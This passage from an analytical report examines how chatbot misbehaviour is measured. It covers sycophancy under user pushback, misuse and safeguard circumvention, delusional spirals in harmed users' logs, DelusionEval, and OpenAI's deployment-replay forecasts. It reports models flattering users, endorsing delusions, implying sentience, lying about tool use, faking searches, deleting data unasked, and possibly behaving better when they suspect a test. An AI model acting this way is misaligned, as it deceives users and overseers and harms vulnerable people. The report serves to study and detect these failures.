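share with pushback = 0.12 × 21% + 0.88 × 15% ≈ 15.7%

About 2.8% of guidance conversations (15.7% × 18%) would then contain both pushback and sycophancy, and about 7.6% (84.3% × 9%) would contain sycophancy alone. Nearly three quarters of the sycophantic conversations would involve no pushback, so a test that included only users who push back would miss most of the sycophancy.

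### A gap in the overall rate

Those two groups add up to 10.4% of guidance conversations, but Anthropic reports an overall sycophancy rate of 9%. Rounding can't fully explain the difference, because even if every published percentage were as low as rounding allows, the total would be about 9.9%, which still rounds to 10%.

The 15% figure most likely weights the other eight domains equally. Health and careers account for more than half of the guidance conversations, so if people push back less on those subjects, the true share of conversations with pushback is lower than 15.7%. That share would have to be no more than about 11% for overall sycophancy to be 9%. Alternatively, Anthropic may have compared the 18% and 9% rates only in conversations long enough for the user to push back. Anthropic does not explain the difference in its post.

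The 18% and 9% cannot refer to relationship conversations alone, because the rate for those conversations was 25% and any weighted average of the two figures must fall between 9% and 18%.

### Why the link may not be causal

Anthropic believes that pushback makes Claude more sycophantic. It suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic, combined with hearing only one side, makes it harder to stay neutral under pressure. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth on its answer after the user objected. Pressure seems to have changed the model's behaviour in this case, but the percentages alone can't show how often this happens.

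Conversation length could produce the same pattern. Suppose 90% of conversations have three turns and 10% have 30. Every turn has a 2% chance of pushback and, independently, a 1% chance of a sycophantic reply. Sycophancy would then appear in about 14% of the conversations with pushback and 4% of those without, even though neither affects the other, because long conversations have more turns in which each can occur. Anthropic's post mentions no adjustment for length.

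The order of events is also unclear, because the published rates describe whole conversations. A user might object to a reply because it was flattering. Claude's behaviour can also provoke pushback. Anthropic reports early results from the Oxford group in its pilot with outside researchers, in which refusal or disagreement by Claude was associated with pushback from users.

The grader's criteria may widen the gap further. One criterion is whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, which it can fail to do only if someone challenges it. Anthropic manually checked a small subset of the grader's results, using conversations that users had shared as feedback.

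There is also a bias in the other direction, because users have little reason to push back if Claude agrees with them from the start. The conversations without pushback therefore probably include many in which Claude was sycophantic immediately, so comparing the two groups could understate how often Claude gives way after first disagreeing.

Subject matter explains little of the gap in sycophancy between conversations with and without pushback, at least when subjects are divided only into relationships and everything else. The sycophancy rate is 25% for relationships and about 7% for other subjects. If sycophancy depended only on that division, the rates with and without pushback would differ by less than one percentage point. Pushback doesn't explain why relationship advice is so sycophantic, either. If only pushback mattered, the rate for relationships would be about 11%, less than half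 the actual figure.

Salmani and Lewis's experiment, in which replies became less safe under sustained pressure, makes some causal effect plausible. The size of the effect in real advice conversations is unknown, and it changes with each model. Anthropic used the patterns of pushback it had found to write artificial relationship conversations for training, then tested Claude Opus 4.7 on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. A laboratory could still use the share of users who push back, but it would have to measure how each new model responds to them.

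### Disagreement, friction and attack

Outside personal advice, much apparent resistance is ordinary correction. Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of Claude.ai conversations, but they defined it as anything that slowed the user's progress, including vague requests and wrong answers. They attributed 38.6% of these cases to the model alone, 19.4% to the user alone, and 42.0% to both, typically when the user made a vague request and Claude misread it.

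Friction led to progress in 81.5% of conversations where users challenged Claude's reasoning and in 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error. A model that changes its answer because the user is right has not drifted. Estimating drift would require knowing how often users push back against correct answers, and neither this study nor the guidance study separates those cases. Users rejected Claude's work outright in only 1–2% of conversations, whatever the stakes of the task.

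Deliberate attacks are rarer still. Shao and colleagues found them in about 0.3% of all conversations, but that rate could easily be too low. Their instructions were to record the primary cause of the friction, so a hostile user whose request was also unclear might be counted under vagueness. An attack that worked at once would cause no friction and would not be counted.

The 0.3% also comes from clusters of written answers, which Anthropic advises against using to measure prevalence. The researchers describe some users responding to friction by putting more pressure on the model after a refusal. This is the condition closest to Salmani and Lewis's experiment, but the paper presents it as an example and does not report how common it was.

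### Attempted misuse

A much larger figure comes from the clusters that Anthropic redacted or removed before giving its outside researchers the results.

| Study | Product | Share of clusters affected | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The 3% to 4% figure does not measure how many conversations involve an attempt to break the rules. Anthropic chose what to withhold by looking at cluster descriptions, so one sensitive sentence in a description could affect every conversation in the cluster, including harmless ones. In the Stanford data, the affected clusters held more than twice as many conversations as the average cluster. Large clusters tend to be broad, so these were more likely to include ordinary conversations. Anthropic also reviewed the clusters for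 privacy and quality, so it may have made some of the cuts for reasons unrelated to misuse.

The redacted share could also understate attempted misuse. Anthropic says that, of the clusters describing misuse, it withheld only those that showed how users got around its safeguards. People who made a prohibited request in plain words and left after a refusal would therefore mostly remain in the released data. This means the redacted share is neither an upper nor a lower limit on attempted misuse. It suggests that such attempts are not extremely rare, but it is not suitable as a base rate.

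The METR figure also describes a different population, Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Someone planning to misuse the tool would have a good reason not to agree.

Researchers can apply automated moderation to public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but a flag usually marks the content of a message, not the user's intention. Moderation may flag a violent scene in a novel and miss a calmly worded request for dangerous help. The share of flagged messages therefore mixes fiction, curiosity and attacks, and is little evidence of how often users kept pressing after a refusal.

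Counting the requests that safety classifiers block can also overstate the number of attackers. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cybersecurity. The classifiers therefore block some harmless or borderline requests. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The share of blocked requests would therefore differ between the three models even if the same people sent the same messages to each.

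### Abuse and the conversations Claude ends

Companies publish even less about abuse directed at the model itself. Shao and colleagues found that users were rude to Claude in 0.9% of conversations, but this figure is too broad and uncertain to use as a rate of abuse.

For its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used Clio to screen 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model for signs that Claude was distressed. It flagged 1,382 of them, or 0.55%. Anthropic leaves open whether such expressions reflect any experience. The most common cause was repeated requests for harmful, unethical or graphic content. Persistent requests seemed to move Claude from standard refusals to expressions of distress. This change in behaviour within a conversation fits the definition of drift.

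The 0.55% measures how often Claude showed distress, not how often users were abusive. A conversation in which Claude calmly refused fifty demands would not count. Other conversations counted because Claude kept failing at a technical task, often as the user grew more frustrated, or because users questioned it about its consciousness. One cluster of repeated requests for unethical content held 3.98% of the distressed conversations, about 55, or 0.02% of the whole sample. Similar requests may have ended up in other clusters, so this is probably an underestimate.

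Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end a conversation. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Anthropic describes this as a last resort against persistent abuse or harmful requests, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. It calls these cases "extreme edge cases" and says the vast majority of users will never notice the feature, but gives no rate.

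The number of conversations Claude ends would be an imperfect count of abuse, even if Anthropic published it. Claude can also end a conversation because the user asks it to. It has instructions not to end one when someone may be about to harm themselves or others, however abusive that person is. And because ending a conversation is a last resort, the count would leave out users who were abusive for a few messages and then stopped.

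Before releasing Claude's ability to end conversations, Anthropic tested it with 850 simulated users in 18 categories. Claude most often ended conversations about harmful content, privacy violations or sexual material. These results can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are in real use, because Anthropic deliberately overrepresented worrying behaviour.

More recent figures suggest that hostility rarely shows in the model's tone. *Section 5*, a summary of part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated judges rated the model's emotional tone as neutral in 96.0% of Claude Code use inside Anthropic and 88.9% of use outside it. The rest includes both positive and negative tone. Negative tone appeared almost exclusively when the model had failed at a task and the user criticised it. In simulated conversations, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 became more negative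 from turn to turn, but Mythos Preview did not. A newer model can therefore show less distress even if users are just as abusive, so distress is a poor long-term measure of abuse.

### Who is missing and who appears too often

Bans reduce the number of attacks in the data, but whether that is an error depends on what is being measured. Suppose 1,000 attackers join a service in a month, and each would have 100 conversations if the company didn't ban them after ten. The model then receives 10,000 hostile conversations instead of 100,000, and 10,000 is the right number for a test meant to reflect actual use. If the company also excludes banned accounts from its research sample, the sample omits all 10,000 and the estimate will be too low.

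Bans also affect which attacks last. An obvious attacker may lose access after a few messages, while someone who works slowly and words each request carefully can continue for longer. The long attacks that remain are therefore the ones a classifier is most likely to miss.

Researchers exclude other attackers when they choose which conversations to study. Sharma and colleagues screened out jailbreak attempts, and Anthropic's outside-researcher pilot left out developers who reach Claude through their own software, which is probably how someone would automate thousands of attempts.

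Free websites that require no account have the opposite bias. They attract people who want to test a model's limits, and a person banned from a commercial service can continue there. A company's figures could therefore leave out an attacker who is prominent in a public collection.

Because attackers try repeatedly, they also make up a larger share of conversations than of users. If 1% of users are attackers and each has ten times as many conversations as an ordinary user, they account for about 9% of conversations. Keeping one conversation per user, as Anthropic did in the guidance study, would bring their share back to 1%. But an attacker who opens a new account after every ban would still count several times.

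## Transcripts from people who were harmed

Company usage studies cover millions of conversations but rarely follow one person across conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

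The researchers found some participants through a survey advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists also referred people whose stories they had investigated. One participant had died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. The researchers left out non-English logs, logs they could not process, and logs with no evidence of delusions, so everyone in the sample shows signs of delusion.

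### Labelling the messages

Moore and colleagues wrote 28 *codes*, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a single message, such as declare romantic interest. The codes cover sycophancy, the relationship between user and chatbot, delusional content, mental health, and suicide or violence. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and rated each code's fit from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

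By this method, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The sentience code is broad enough to count a chatbot writing "I love you". Both percentages are averages of the participants' individual rates, so the heaviest users don't dominate them. Pooling all the messages gives 15.3% and about 24%.

For each code, the researchers checked Gemini's labels by having three people judge ten messages it had flagged and ten chosen at random, 560 in all. Gemini's labels matched the majority's 77.9% of the time. But Gemini flagged 49 of the 280 random messages, while the human majority flagged only 25, so many of the published rates are probably too high.

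The sentience label did well, with people confirming 13 of the 14 flagged messages. For delusional thinking, they confirmed 8 of 12 flagged messages but also found delusions in 2 of the 8 that Gemini had not flagged. Applying those results to the pooled rate gives

true share ≈ 15.3% × 8/12 + 84.7% × 2/8 ≈ 31%

Twenty messages are too few to establish the rate. The estimate would be 21% if Gemini had missed one delusional message instead of two, and 10% if it had missed none.

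The count of suicidal messages is more reliable, because two researchers read all 81 that Gemini flagged and confirmed 69. That is about 0.04% of users' messages, close to the 0.05% that OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT overall, although OpenAI's estimate also includes implicit signs. Only three of the 19 people sent more than four such messages. A monitor that checked only for suicidal language could easily have missed most of the other 16.

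### What the averages hide

The logs average about 82 messages per conversation (391,562 / 4,761) and about 250 conversations per person (4,761 / 19). At two messages per turn, 82 messages is about 41 turns, compared with six in the donated ChatGPT histories described earlier. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, but the median had only 14, so even people who were harmed had many short conversations.

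The average per person is just as misleading. One participant supplied 31% of all the messages, and the top three supplied 57%. Five people supplied only one conversation each, presumably one they thought important, while the other 14 supplied an average of 340 conversations.

Moore and colleagues do not report how many conversations passed 100 messages, but a minimum can be calculated from their statistics for each participant. One person had 323 conversations with a median of 106 messages, so at least 162 of them passed 100. Another had 83 with a median of 196, which adds at least 42. Each of the other 17 people had at least one conversation of more than 100 messages. The total is at least 221 conversations, or 4.6%, and the true figure is probably much higher.

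### Which messages go with longer conversations

To see which messages preceded long exchanges, the researchers fitted this equation separately for each code:

log(messages remaining) = *a* + *b* × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + *c* × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Raising *e* to the power *b* gives the ratio of the remaining conversation length with the code to the length without it. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

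The equation does not separate any effect of romance on conversation length from differences between people. People who like romantic role-play may also like long conversations, so the two could go together even if neither causes the other. There is some reason to suspect this, because romantic messages make up about 14% of all user messages but only 5.8% of the average participant's, which means they come disproportionately from the heaviest users.

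### From harmed users to all users

These transcripts show how common a condition is among people who were harmed. They do not show how many people are harmed, or how many others had similar conversations without harm. Let *H* mean that a user was harmed and *C* that the user had at least one conversation of 125 messages or more. All 19 participants meet condition *C*, so the sample's estimate of P(*C* | *H*), the probability of *C* among harmed users, is 100%. A developer would more likely want P(*H* | *C*), the probability of harm among users with such conversations. Bayes' rule connects them:

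P(*H* | *C*) = P(*C* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*C*)

The missing numbers are P(*H*), the share of all users who are harmed, and P(*C*), the share who have such a conversation, both over the same period. Purely illustrative values show how much depends on them:

| Users harmed, P(*H*) | Users with a long conversation, P(*C*) | Harmed share of those users, P(*H* given *C*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.02% |
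| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2% |

In every row, at least 98% of people with long conversations come to no harm, even though every harmed person had one.

The transcripts are even less help in estimating the base rate of long conversations, because

P(*C*) = P(*C* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*C* | not *H*) × (1 − P(*H*))

If one user in 10,000 is harmed, harmed users contribute at most 0.01 percentage points to P(*C*). The rest comes from people who were not harmed, and the sample includes none of them. Researchers could build a comparison group by applying the same codes to histories donated by ordinary users, such as those Karnam and colleagues collected.

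Estimating P(*H*) is harder. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Dividing 300 by ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users gives one in three million. That is surely far too low, because most people who are harmed will never contact a support group. The weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania reported by OpenAI, 0.07%, is about 2,000 times higher, but it includes people whose illness is unrelated to a chatbot.

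Hospitals can compare cases with a known number of patients. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there and found that AI-induced psychosis was rare, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in 61% of the cases, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis. The search shows how common these cases are among patients, not among chatbot users, and it omits anyone who never sought care.

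Even P(*C* | *H*) depends on who comes forward. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports to the Human Line Project, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. The share mentioning isolation differed by 54 percentage points between the two groups. Delusions were clearly present in 55% of the reports and in all 19 transcript logs. Morrin and colleagues warn against treating any of their figures as a prevalence estimate.

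### Order, spacing and repetition

Transcripts from one person can show how triggers build on one another over time. Eleven of the 19 logs have dates, and they span 346 to 1,006 days. One participant first asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted and revised the message across several conversations. This carried the altered behaviour into new conversations even without a memory feature.

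For 12 of the 14 people who supplied more than one conversation, the longest came in the first half of their list, so the histories don't fit a simple pattern of ever longer conversations.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates how users and chatbots influence each other, based on the order of messages in logs from 19 people. In its model, each message endorsing a delusion makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but took 0.8 turns to halve. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest on average and lasted longest, halving every 2.5 replies.

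This makes spacing important. After *k* further replies, the influence remaining from one chatbot endorsement is

remaining influence = initial influence × 0.5^(*k* / 2.5)

If the chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, the overlapping influences add up to about 4.2 times the influence of a single endorsement, compared with about 1.07 times if it does so in every tenth reply. A lab experiment that spread ten delusional exchanges across ten separate conversations would therefore miss most of the build-up that ten in a row could produce.

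A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the data much better than one in which it did not. This is evidence of a feedback loop but doesn't prove one, since a shared topic could also make both sides' delusional messages cluster. Labelling errors could cluster too, because the classifier's input for each message included the three before it.

### DelusionEval: replaying the transcripts

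Much of the same team then used the transcripts to test other models. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's logs. They gave each model a *prefix*, the part of the real conversation up to a chosen user message, and had it write the next reply. The next prefix included the original chatbot's reply instead of the tested model's, so every model received the same history. GPT-5.1 then judged each new reply for one of 16 behaviours.

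The models date from spring 2026 or earlier. These are the percentages of replies that showed four of the behaviours:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
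| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but models that were newer, larger or did more reasoning were not consistently better across all behaviours. Dropping any one participant did not reverse the main comparisons between models.

The researchers looked for excerpts in which the original chatbot had often shown the behaviour, then checked by hand that it was there, so these percentages don't measure how often models drift in ordinary use or even in the participants' full histories. This selection also helps explain why GPT-4o scored far below the original transcripts, although it had written most of them. If a model endorses a delusion half the time and researchers keep only the cases where it did, the original replies will score 100% and new replies about 50%. The original conversations may also have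 included memories and hidden instructions that the test lacked, in which case the test would understate the problem in real use.

Using fixed prefixes makes the comparison fair but sometimes unrealistic. A model that would have questioned a delusion at the second message still has to continue from nine replies endorsing it. This could make the model look worse than it would in a conversation of its own, because chatbots' earlier messages seemed to strongly influence their later ones in Mehta and colleagues' analysis. The method still tests whether a model can recover after drift has begun.

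The researchers also varied how much earlier conversation GPT-5.4 received. With 350 extra messages before the excerpt, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the two figures come from different sets of excerpts. A separate analysis adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. In that analysis, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendly attachment by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

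This evidence that length matters is stronger than the evidence from the coding sessions described earlier. But the added messages came from the same troubled conversations, and an equally long stretch of recipes or spreadsheet formulas might have had little effect.

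## Replaying real traffic to predict how often models misbehave

DelusionEval replayed conversations that had gone badly. Replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations can instead show how often a model fails in everyday use. OpenAI now does this before releasing a model, using a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues tested it on four ChatGPT models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. When a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common, the method usually predicted the direction of the change. Overall, though, it predicted rates no better than assuming they would stay the same.

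### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers pick user messages from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not recorded before. Classifiers, here called graders, then label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies they flag is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

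With this method, nobody has to decide in advance what might trigger drift. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a random sample of 200,000 messages will contain about 100 of them, even if nobody looks for them. It will also contain about 20 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Combinations of triggers, such as distress late in a long conversation, also appear about as often as they do in real use.

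The researchers sample messages rather than conversations, so replies late in long conversations are as common in the test as in the original traffic. The resulting misbehavior rate is a share of replies, not of conversations or users.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. All were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The researchers excluded users who had opted out of training on their data, business customers, developers, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history. As with OpenAI's usage data, these exclusions may leave out some of the most emotional conversations.

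Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to distinguish from real ones, which matters because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven involve prohibited content, such as hate speech, and most of the other nine involve deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. Two of the 20 are close to drift. "Mental health" covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "emotional reliance" covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot.

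The researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Across three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where it predicted no change because no model failed any of the prompts. When other kinds of misbehaviour are included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of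 large changes. For prohibited content, with small changes included, it was correct in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
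| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The strongest baseline was the previous model's rate, used as the prediction for the new model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable ones. This is partly to be expected, since the previous rate must be a poor prediction for a category that has changed a lot. A laboratory also can't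 know before release which categories will change, so it can't limit the simulation to those.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The forecast drew on roughly 200,000 replies, so its rate corresponds to about three cases. The actual rate would have produced about 70, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

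Both forecasts related to drift were too low, and in both cases the previous model's rate was closer to the truth. The mental health forecast was based on about six cases, and the actual rate would have produced about ten, so chance could explain that error. The gap for emotional reliance, about 21 cases against about 64, is too large for chance to explain.

Even an accurate forecast predicts only how often the graders will flag replies. Suppose the mental health grader wrongly flags three harmless replies in every 100,000. It would make these mistakes before and after release, so the forecast could look accurate even though more than half of the 5.2 flags per 100,000 were wrong. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

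### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people's conversations change, or because the test environment (the software, instructions and tools around the model) differs from the live service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own conversations from after the release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / actual rate = (replay rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / replay rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate)

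The first ratio measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the effect of the test environment. These effects can partly cancel out, but the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service. They say they have since fixed this.

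Conversations from December and January were a reasonable substitute for those in March, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use base rates from past traffic. But rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week while the same model was in use, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the difference between successive models. OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available.

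The environment is hardest to reproduce for software agents. An unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live systems, so another language model has to imitate the tools. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A judging model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and tried to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

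According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI later used this approach to replay 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

The replay was less convincing to the newer model, Astra. Its written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. The difference between Astra and Sol remained when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed such awareness. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so Astra's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher.

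### One reply at a time

Deployment Simulation can detect some kinds of drift. If a user has spent 40 turns describing a conspiracy, the new model receives all 40 before it replies, so the test includes the effects of length, pressure and distress. But the earlier replies came from another model, and the test ends after one new reply, so it can't measure how the new model's own messages affect its later ones. In Mehta and colleagues' analysis of harmed users' transcripts, a chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest and longest-lasting influence on what it wrote later.

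In an invented example, the old model never endorses a delusion. The new model endorses one in 1% of its replies until its first endorsement in a conversation, and in 50% after that. The replay always gives the new model a history free of endorsements, so the forecast is 1%. In real 20-turn conversations with deluded users, the average would be about 5.4%, because an early endorsement makes later ones more likely. As in DelusionEval, the forecast can also be too high if the old model often endorsed delusions.

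In the error analysis, no rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5 when GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's, even though both the users and the model that wrote the earlier replies were different. This suggests that which model wrote the history made only a modest difference in these cases. However, the two models are closely related, and the change in the mix of users could have hidden part of the effect. A new model with a very different character could depart further from the old histories.

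Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several turns. They report that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they don't give figures from those experiments or say how many turns they simulated.

Any benefit from extra turns may have been too small to notice beside the large errors from the test environment. Continuing a conversation also requires a simulated user, and an unrealistic one could introduce as much error as the extra turns remove. Nubank's simulated customers, for instance, typically wrote twice as many messages as its real customers.

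The result may also hold for most of the 20 categories but not for drift. A model can invent a fact or misreport a search in any reply, with no build-up. Emotional reliance seems more likely to develop over time, and its forecast was among the worst. The graders also judged only whether the last reply broke a rule, not whether the model had changed since the start of the conversation, so they would not have counted a model that gradually became more flattering without breaking a rule.

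OpenAI's announcement named multi-turn simulation as a possible improvement, but in the test of GPT-6 Astra three months later, the model still wrote only one new turn per conversation. A coding agent can take hundreds of actions in a single turn, so the test can cover long stretches of independent work, but it cannot show how the model would behave after another 20 messages from a distressed person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in long-running internal use that the company's tests had missed, and recommends matching the length of test runs to real use.

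### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts of how often each model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right half the time.

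Replaying old conversations can reveal kinds of failure that first appear in a newer model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was about as common when that model was run on WildChat as it was in real use. Individual forecasts could still be far off, and covering 95% of them requires allowing for errors of up to a factor of 11.

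WildChat was much less useful for predicting misbehaviour connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six. But a second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, also showed that the forecasts for the six were significantly worse, probably because WildChat contains little agentic work.

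The test is probably also weak at detecting drift that appears late in a conversation. About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The test also rewrites only the last reply in each conversation, so long conversations are no more likely to be selected than short ones. They therefore make up a smaller share of the test than they would if the researchers had sampled individual messages, as they did with ChatGPT traffic.

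Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model was deceptive. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The detection floor

Some behaviours are too rare to appear in even a realistic replay. A test of 100,000 replies has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99997^100,000) of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies. Sheahan and Carroll give 0.003% as the lowest rate that their WildChat test can reliably detect. At ChatGPT's volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour with that rate would occur about 75,000 times a day.

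Estimating how often a behaviour occurs takes more data than detecting it once. A sample of this size would contain three cases on average, but random variation could easily produce one or six, giving estimates of 0.001% or 0.006%. An audit for unknown problems needs even more cases, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. As a result, even with 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the lowest rate the audit could reliably detect was 0.00286%, almost the same as for detecting one case of a known behaviour in 100,000 conversations.

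The rate of drift can easily fall below this floor. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and the model responds badly to one in ten of them, a test of 100,000 replies would contain one bad reply on average, and 37% of such tests would contain none.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* offers one way around the floor. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each prompt in a small set is to produce a harmful answer over many attempts, then extrapolate to a much larger set. For example, they might use 100 failed jailbreaks to forecast whether any of 100,000 similar ones would succeed. The technique in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead concentrates computation on partly written replies that seem likely to end in the rare outcome. This technique helps when the reply is rare, but not when the sample lacks the kind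 of conversation that leads to it.

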